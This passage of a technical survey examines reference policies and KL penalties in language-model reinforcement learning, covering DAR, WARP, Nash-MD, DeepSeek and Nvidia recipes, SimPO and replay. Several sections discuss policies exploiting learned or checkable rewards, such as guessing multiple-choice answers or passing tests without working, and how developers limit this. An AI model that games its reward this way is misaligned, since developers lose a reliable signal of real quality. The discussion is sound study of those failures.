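They also added the two penalties to PPO, which should better isolate the effect of the reference. The version that kept PPO's clipping won 60 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO, but the model that judged them also supplied the training rewards. This version used α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, so its lasting penalty of 0.009 was almost the same as the penalty from a fixed reference at 0.01, a setting they had also tried for ordinary PPO. It also used three times the learning rate and one pass over each batch instead of four,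 and these changes could explain the gain as easily as the reference could.

DAR's curves of reward against KL divergence lie above those of the baselines, but the two are plotted against different quantities. The baselines are plotted against their divergence from the starting model, π₀, and DAR is plotted against its weighted penalty, α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t). With α = 0.1, a DAR policy that is 50 nats from π₀ and 1 nat from π_t appears at 5.9 nats, while a GRPO policy equally far from π₀ appears at 50. The curves therefore cannot show whether DAR reaches a higher reward at a given distance from the starting model. Because the vertical axis is the training reward, they cannot show whether DAR reaches a higher gold reward either.

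Varying α at a fixed β gives more direct evidence on over-optimization. As α fell, the scores rose and the responses grew longer. At α = 0, with no pull toward π₀, the responses became needlessly long and 8 percent of them never reached an end marker. Lowering α also lowers αβ, the strength of the lasting penalty, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of that strength from the effect of the reference's position. It does suggest that even a small weight on π₀ is useful.

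### The memory of a moving average

A moving-average reference needs only one penalty. After each update, the developer replaces the reference's parameters with a weighted average that gives weight μ to the policy's parameters and 1 − μ to the reference's previous ones, as in the soft updates of Trust Region DPO. After n such steps, the starting parameters have a weight of (1 − μ)ⁿ in the reference, so a smaller μ preserves the starting model's influence for longer.

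| Merging rule | Steps until the starting weight halves | Starting weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 (fixed reference) | never | 1 |
| μ = 0.01, every 10 steps | 690 | 0.37 |
| μ = 0.01, every step | 69 | 0.00004 |
| μ = 0.1, every step | 7 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| μ = 1, every step (constant reset) | 1 | 0 |

The later parameters in the average also descend from the starting model, so the reference may still resemble it even after the starting model's own weight in the average has become tiny. But nothing pulls the policy back toward the starting model. As in Trust Region DPO, each merge after an exact round adds roughly μr/β to the reference's log-probabilities, and that addition never decays. The mixture of He and colleagues instead keeps the starting model in the reference and lets the effect of old rewards fade.

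The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows the effect on over-optimization. Suppose training solves every round exactly at β = 10, the mixture gives π₀ a weight of α = 0.2, and the moving average has μ = 0.1. The expected gold reward after a given number of rounds is as follows.

| Reference | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
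| Mixture with the starting model | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Moving average | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −2.00 |
| Reset every round | 0.32 | −0.86 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The moving average only postpones the collapse. That may be enough in practice if training ends in time.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used a moving-average reference to train Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, by reinforcement learning. Their method averages parameters in three ways:

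1. Two policies start from the same model and train separately, with the prompts in different orders. Each has a penalty toward its own moving average.
2. Spherical interpolation merges the two trained policies.
3. A final interpolation moves the merged model back toward the model from which the round began, usually keeping 30 percent of the change.

The result becomes the starting point for the next iteration.

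The second step, spherical interpolation, avoids the unintended shrinkage that plain averaging causes. Ramé and colleagues found that the parameter changes from separate runs are almost perpendicular. The plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 71 percent as long as either one, so it lies closer to the starting model. Spherical interpolation preserves the length by giving each change a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5. It produced higher rewards than plain averaging, with a slightly higher KL divergence.

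The third step deliberately shrinks the merged model, and Ramé and colleagues tried to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the two runs. Their rule keeps a fraction 2c/(1 + c) of the merged change, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two runs' changes. With c = 0.05, it keeps less than 10 percent. They took the rule from an earlier geometric argument, but the fraction is also the empirical Bayes shrinkage factor for the average of two noisy measurements of the same quantity, when c estimates the share of signal in each.

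The rule failed because c was close to zero, so 30 percent was chosen by experiment. A likely reason for the low c is that different parameter changes can improve the responses in similar ways. If so, the differences between two runs are not all noise, contrary to the statistical rule's assumption.

The pull in the third step does not last either, because each iteration interpolates toward its own starting point and 30 percent of every new change accumulates. The developer can restore a pull toward the original SFT model by interpolating toward it after the last iteration, and can choose the amount without retraining.

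Ramé and colleagues measured KL divergence from the SFT model, which makes their curves easier to compare than DAR's. At a given divergence, the moving-average reference generally gave a higher reward than a fixed one, although a fixed reference at β = 0.01 matched it at small divergences. This comparison used μ = 0.1, whereas the other experiments mostly used 0.01. But they measured reward with the same model they had used for training. It was the largest available, so they had no stronger one to act as a gold reward, and they caution that it is accurate only near the SFT model.

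Side-by-side ratings against other companies' models provide an outside check, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5 where positive scores favor the trained model. Against the second version of Mistral 7B, the policy with only a moving-average reference scored 0.16, the same as Google's released Gemma 1.1. WARP scored 0.23 after one iteration, 0.26 after three and 0.24 after five. The ratings stopped improving after the third iteration, while the curves of training reward against divergence kept improving slightly. The ratings include no policy trained with a fixed reference, so they support the merging steps but not the choice of reference.

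### EMA Policy Gradient

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyze how far a policy runs ahead of its moving-average reference. Let s be the learning rate, g the gradient of the reward, and λ the curvature of the KL divergence, all along one direction in the space of parameters. If g and λ change slowly, the gap between policy and reference follows

next gap = (1 − μ − sβλ) × gap + sg.

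The gap converges if sβλ is below 2 − μ in every direction. Between 1 − μ and 2 − μ it oscillates before settling, and above 2 − μ the oscillations grow. This condition limits how strong the penalty can be for a given learning rate. The limit is highest for a fixed reference, so the condition does not favor a moving one. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales them.

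The size of the gap is more informative about over-optimization. It settles at sg/(μ + sβλ), after which the policy and the reference move together, by μ times the gap at each step. With a moving-average reference, the penalty therefore slows the policy but doesn't stop it. If sβλ is 0.01, the policy moves at half the speed it would without the penalty when μ = 0.01, and at one eleventh of that speed when μ = 0.001. The policy stops only when the reference is fixed (μ = 0), at the point where the penalty balances the reward.

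Zhang and Ba merged 1 percent of the policy into the reference every ten steps, using GRPO as the base algorithm with β = 0.001. In one task, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. The average percentages of correct answers on seven test sets were as follows.

| Reference and penalty | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, penalty from sampled tokens | 31.2 |
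| Moving average, penalty from sampled tokens | 34.8 |
| Moving average, reverse KL over the likeliest tokens | 36.4 |
| Moving average, forward KL over the likeliest tokens | 42.3 |

The moving average added 3.6 points, and a different calculation of the penalty added up to 7.5 more. GRPO normally estimates the KL divergence at each position from the single token it sampled. Zhang and Ba instead sum the divergence over the most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample, which makes the penalty less noisy. They point out that GRPO's usual estimate has the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), although its value estimates the reverse divergence. The gain from 34.8 to 42.3 therefore did not involve a change in the KL direction of the gradient, but the better run also used half the learning rate.

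The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 52.8 percent. Zhang and Ba credit the moving average with the improvement. They report that it also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests better coverage. As with GGPO, the benchmarks use the same kind of answer check as training, so they cannot show whether a moving average reduces over-optimization of a learned reward.

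Zhang and Ba also tested WARP on the search task, where it scored only 10.6 percent. They attribute the low score to WARP's use of a whole-response penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. A separate penalty on each token ignores those later effects, so training no longer targets exactly the optimum π*. The per-token penalty may still work better when responses are long and the reward is reliable. WARP as published also differs from GRPO in its basic algorithm and merging steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty alone.

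### Playing against a mixture

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) combines the current policy with the reference for a different purpose. It replaces the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. Such a model can represent preferences that form a cycle. For example, two thirds of people might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A Bradley–Terry model would have to give all three responses the same score.

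Training then becomes a game between two policies. The payoff to policy π against an opponent π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players use the same policy there, and applying the formula for π* to each player's choice gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

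The reward of a response is thus its probability of beating the equilibrium policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a game-theory concept in which players choose better options more often but not always. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, the log-odds between two responses can differ from those under the reference by at most 1/β. This rules out the unlimited rewards of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but at β = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, the log-odds can still shift by up to 125 nats.

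The algorithm, Nash-MD, makes a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference in every round. With a step size η, the reference has a weight of ηβ in the mixture. The next policy is

π_next ∝ π_mix exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

This is the update of He and colleagues with α = ηβ and a total strength of 1/η, so the lasting strength is β. But the reward here also changes each round, because the mixture is both the opponent and the reference. With decreasing step sizes, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium after T exact rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.008, this bound falls below 1 nat only after about 125,000 rounds.

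The version for language models takes a single gradient step in each round, which simplifies the penalty. At the start of a round, the penalty toward the current policy has zero slope, so the gradient of the penalty toward the mixture is a fraction of the gradient of the penalty toward the fixed reference. Munos and colleagues apply an ordinary penalty toward the SFT model and use the mixture only as the opponent. They sample the opponent's responses by mixing the two models token by token, which only approximates the mixture over whole responses.

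"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" describes experiments that trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, varying the weight of the SFT model in the opponent. PaLM 2, a much larger model not used in training, then compared the summaries with those from ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model.

| Weight of the SFT model in the opponent | Wins against ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
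| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (SFT model alone) | 14.8% |

The decline at high weights is clear. A policy trained only against the SFT model beat it in 94 percent of comparisons. When most responses win, the comparison hardly distinguishes good ones from better ones. The advantage of a small weight over self-play is less certain, because the results for weights between 0 and 0.5 vary irregularly. Munos and colleagues also tried a moving average of the policy as the opponent. It won 46.8 percent of comparisons with the ordinary policy when each step replaced 0.1 percent of the average, and 32.0 percent when each step replaced 0.05 percent.

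Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration. They warn that the comparison with ordinary training is not quite fair, because the two methods use different learned models of preference. The experiment also provides little evidence about how to choose a reference policy, since every run in the table kept the SFT model as the target of its penalty. The preference model can also have exploitable errors. At best, it agreed with human judgements on about 78 percent of test pairs, compared with 76 percent for the reward model.

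Later methods kept the regularized game but changed the opponent or the data. Munos and colleagues point to an online version of IPO, which approximates the equilibrium by self-play, and to MTPO, which extends the game to conversations with several turns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Ye and colleagues extended the game to stored data. MTPO's penalty uses the same mixture as Nash-MD, but its opponent is the current policy. MTPO also converges to the equilibrium, but its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest nonzero probability that the reference gives to any response. That probability is extremely small for a language model, so poor coverage in the reference weakens the guarantee. The bound for Nash-MD does not depend on this probability.

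## Reference policies in released models, and training without one

Many developers of released models publish their choice of reference policy. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models traces a shift from a fixed SFT reference to a small penalty or none at all. The technical reports *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from DeepSeek, and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, give more detail.

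| Model | Reference policy | Penalty and updates |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT model | Fixed reference |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Recent copy of the policy | β = 0.001, reset every 400 steps |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 1.5B (2025) | Recent copy of the policy | β = 0.0001, reset when progress faltered |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None | No KL penalty |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | No KL penalty |
| TMax (2026) | None | No KL penalty |

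### From a fixed reference to resets

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, penalizing it at every token for diverging from the SFT model. OpenAI also rewarded the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text, because preference training had lowered its scores on public language benchmarks. This reward equals −KL(text‖π) plus a constant, so it acts as a forward KL penalty toward a second target, the distribution of pretraining text. The SFT penalty compared the policy with the SFT model only on responses to the training prompts, which may be why it did not protect other abilities.

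An earlier project, from 2019, adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. At each step, a controller multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative gap between the actual and target divergence, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. β could therefore change by at most 2 percent per step.

Like the James–Stein rule, this controller adjusts the pull according to the distance from the target, but it strengthens the pull when the policy has moved too far, whereas James–Stein weakens it as the distance grows. Usefully, the arbitrary scale of the reward no longer matters. If every reward doubles, β eventually doubles too, and the optimal policy stays the same.

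DeepSeek returned to a fixed β but let the reference move. It first trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, from a base model without SFT, so the first reference was the base model. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 stages of 400. If every stage had reached its optimum, the result would match that of a single stage with a β of about 0.00004.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. It also notes that PPO's penalty accumulates over the tokens of a response and so may discourage long reasoning. If the policy and reference differ by 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.001, a 10,000-token response would lose 0.5 in reward, half the value of a correct answer, while a 1,000-token one would lose 0.05.

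Nvidia's developers trained a small reasoning model in eight successive runs, resetting the reference on no fixed schedule but when validation scores fell, improvement stalled or the KL divergence jumped. After the first reset, with the other settings unchanged, a coding score that had dropped sharply recovered. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past gradients, so the new reference may not have caused the recovery. Two later resets came with an increase from 16 to 32 responses per prompt.

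### Recipes with no KL penalty

Some developers of agents, which use tools over many turns, have dropped the penalty altogether. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes use neither a penalty nor a reference. Lambert's group tested a small penalty for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, but left it out because it lowered the reward, even though it made collapses less severe.

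These developers worry more about the gap between the policy being trained and the version that generated the responses. The two can differ because the policy may be updated several times before a long task finishes, and because the training and generation software can compute slightly different probabilities. TMax's training became less stable beyond ten turns, but not below five. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. Like PPO's clipping, this limits each update but not the total distance from the starting model.

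Even a reference that moves this quickly can affect training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models learned from scratch, with a GRPO penalty of β = 0.04 toward the policy that had generated the responses. When the reward came only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made the error grow during training.

The published recipes are weak evidence about which reference is best. They differ in starting model, data, reward, algorithm and length of training, and developers seldom changed the reference alone. The controlled tests of resets by Ackermann and colleagues are more informative. Nvidia's developers compared β = 0 with β = 0.0001 and found that the small penalty slowed the early loss of variety in the model's responses. However, two changes unrelated to the reference also helped, and the comparison did not include a different reference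 at the same β.

The final scores are also hard to interpret. Nvidia's developers used validation scores to decide when to intervene, and the validation set included parts of the benchmarks on which they later scored the model, so the results could be inflated. The largest gain, 54.8 points on logic puzzles, came partly from teaching the model to put its answers in the required format.

### Rewards that a program can check

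For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek and Nvidia mostly used verifiable rewards, which come from a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The usual argument for a reference is that it keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. That argument is weaker here because a correct answer key stays correct however unusual the reasoning becomes.

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. It still needed learned rewards for general helpfulness and safety. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Early stopping thus provided some of the protection against reward hacking that developers usually expect from a reference policy.

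Checkable rewards can also miss what developers want. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a check of the final answer did not penalize. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Nvidia's model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so the developers added a penalty for failing to finish. In multiple-choice questions with four options, a random guess earns full reward a quarter of the time, whatever the reasoning. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A reference policy helps against such exploits only if it rarely produces them.

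A perfect reward also does not determine which correct answers the policy should give. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers five responses, of which three are correct. The starting model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that always gives the first correct response earns the maximum reward. So does a policy that keeps all three in their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

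Without a penalty, the objective has the same value for both policies. With any penalty toward the starting model, the varied policy is better, because its divergence from that model is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 for the other policy. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the varied policy, which is the starting model conditioned on giving a correct answer. Huang and colleagues prove that repeated resets lead to the same limit if every round is exact, so in theory resets do not have to reduce the variety of correct answers.

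With a very small β, however, variety matters little: at β = 0.001, the difference of 1.6 nats is worth only 0.0016 in reward. The policy that repeats one correct answer therefore beats one that keeps the full variety but gets 0.2 percent of its responses wrong. Dymetman argues that this is why training often narrows a model's range of solutions. A real network cannot match the ideal policy exactly, so a smaller β pushes it toward a few reliable answers.

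In principle, high accuracy does not require such a small β. If a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, π* multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate on a problem from 10 to 99 percent requires a β of about 0.15, far above the values in the table. GRPO's rescaling of rewards further weakens the penalties in the table. But π* is difficult to reach by gradient training, as the results on coverage collapse showed.

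### What "no reference" leaves in place

Some methods without a reference model still have a reference policy. An entropy bonus, like the one in Distral, is an example. Suppose there are N possible responses, and the uniform policy u gives each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π‖u) = log N − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy. Adding βH(π) to the objective is therefore the same as penalizing departure from u with strength β. The same equivalence underlies Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for control problems, as *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

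A uniform reference can be reasonable when an agent has few possible actions, but it works badly for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e⁵⁴¹ sequences of 50 tokens. Even if e¹⁰⁰ of them were good summaries, they would make up half of the policy's output only if each earned about 441β more reward than the other sequences.

If the developer also drops the entropy bonus, training has no explicit target, but it still starts from a particular model. In the idealized training described earlier, that model acts as the reference, and stopping sooner acts as a stronger penalty. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. But the pull toward the starting model weakens as training continues, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

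### SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), published in 2024, learns from stored preference pairs without a reference model. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive this loss by repeating the derivation of DPO with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The reward becomes β log π(y|x) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) again cancels. They then divide β by the response's length and add the margin.

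Their derivation treats β as constant before letting it vary with length. Letting it vary from the start adds a term β(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|) inside the logistic function. With β = 2 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, this term is only 0.01, so the connection to entropy is barely affected.

The margin γ is harder to justify from entropy alone. It replaces βm_ref in the DPO loss, where m_ref is the reference's margin on a pair, so a fixed γ acts like a reference that favors every preferred response by the same amount. No single policy can do this when two people disagree about the same pair.

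Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed margin still approximates a real reference, because m_ref stayed within a fairly narrow range when they trained a small model with DPO. But they plotted averages over batches, which vary much less than the individual margins that set each pair's weight in training.

### Entropy instead of a KL penalty

SimPO's good results led Çağatan and Akgün to ask whether an entropy bonus could also replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts using RLOO and a learned reward model. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare the summaries with those in the dataset, as a test separate from the training reward.

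At 1 billion parameters, the SFT model won 30 to 35 percent of comparisons, and well-tuned runs with a KL penalty won about 50 to 55 percent. Every run with an entropy bonus over-optimized at the learning rate that suited the KL penalty. At a tenth of that rate, the entropy runs did reasonably well, but a run with no bonus also won about 50 percent. The low learning rate, rather than the bonus, seems to have prevented over-optimization.

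The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse, and none of its runs with the entropy bonus beat the SFT model, even at one twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty over the same number of steps. Tightening PPO's clipping did not help either. Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimized, as one might expect if the bonus encourages unlikely text regardless of quality.

Rewarding low entropy instead worked for the smaller model but was unstable for the larger one. A run with a KL penalty but a badly chosen β also over-optimized. The two sizes ended their entropy runs at almost the same KL divergence from the SFT model, but only the larger one collapsed, so distance alone does not explain the collapse. A KL budget that is safe for one model may therefore be too large for another.

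Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids this failure because its stored responses and target margin limit what it can learn. The starting weights and limited training probably help too. The stored responses are not a complete safeguard, because Çağatan and Akgün also saw extreme falls in their probabilities.

### Preserving successes learned during training

A fixed reference can restrain a policy, but it does not include anything the policy has learned since training began. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured how often models lose what they have learned while training on a fixed set of problems. For each test problem, they recorded the highest success rate so far. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting rate to that peak, and the unrecovered loss is the average fall from the peak to the current rate. The net improvement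 is the gain minus the loss.

For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty gained 28.2 points but lost 17.5, for a net improvement of 10.7. The highest observed success rate is partly luck, like the leading batter's early average, so both the gain and the loss can be too large. To check for this, Shen and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint using half of the sampled responses and measured its success rate on the other half.

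They traced part of the forgetting to the order in which the model trained on its own successful responses. The problems that provide a training signal and the solutions a policy produces both change as the policy changes. They collected successful responses from reinforcement learning and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. For one Llama model on coding problems, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

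Shuffling requires future responses, so it isn't possible during live training. The paper's practical remedy was replay, which stores correct responses and keeps training the policy to reproduce them while also training it on its new attempts. Replay gives priority to problems on which the policy recently did badly. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 64 attempts.

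| Model and task | Attempts | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 1 | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 1 | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 64 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 1 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 64 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

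On mathematics and coding, ordinary training improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage, and replay prevented most of that reduction. On the number puzzles, ordinary training stalled within 150 steps. The policy stopped producing correct answers to problems it had once solved, so those problems no longer provided a training signal.

Shen and colleagues also tried a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, with β = 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both settings limited the gain and still led to more forgetting than replay did. On coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited further learning. At high learning rates, the penalty did not reliably prevent collapse, whereas training with replay stayed stable.

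The formula for π* helps explain the difference. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and training raises this to 60 percent. A penalty toward the starting model then pulls the success rate back toward 1 percent. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reaches a related conclusion in a simplified model with one old and one new behavior, where a training target built from a frozen reference can keep or reweight the behaviors already in that reference but cannot add new ones. Resetting the reference would include later successes, but also any forgetting that had already happened.

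Replay can be seen as a different kind of moving reference. Training on stored successes minimizes the forward divergence KL(stored‖π), so the target is a mixture of correct responses from many earlier versions of the policy. The forward direction hardly discourages new responses, so the policy can keep its old solutions while it finds others. But if the check that decides which responses to store accepts an exploit, replay will preserve the exploit just as it preserves correct solutions.
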